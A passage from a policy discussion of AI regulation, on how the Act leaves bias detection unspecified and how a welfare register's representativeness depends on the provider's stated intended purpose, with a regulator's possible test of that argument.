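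Those standards will matter because, as Ceccon and colleagues point out, the Act does not say how to detect bias in practice. Whether a register counts as sufficiently representative also depends on how the provider describes the system's intended purpose. A register that omits 30% of a district's poor households is hard to call representative if the purpose is to find those households, but the provider could argue that it is complete if the purpose is to rank registered households. A regulator could test that argument by asking who is supposed to receive the payments and whether all of them can register.
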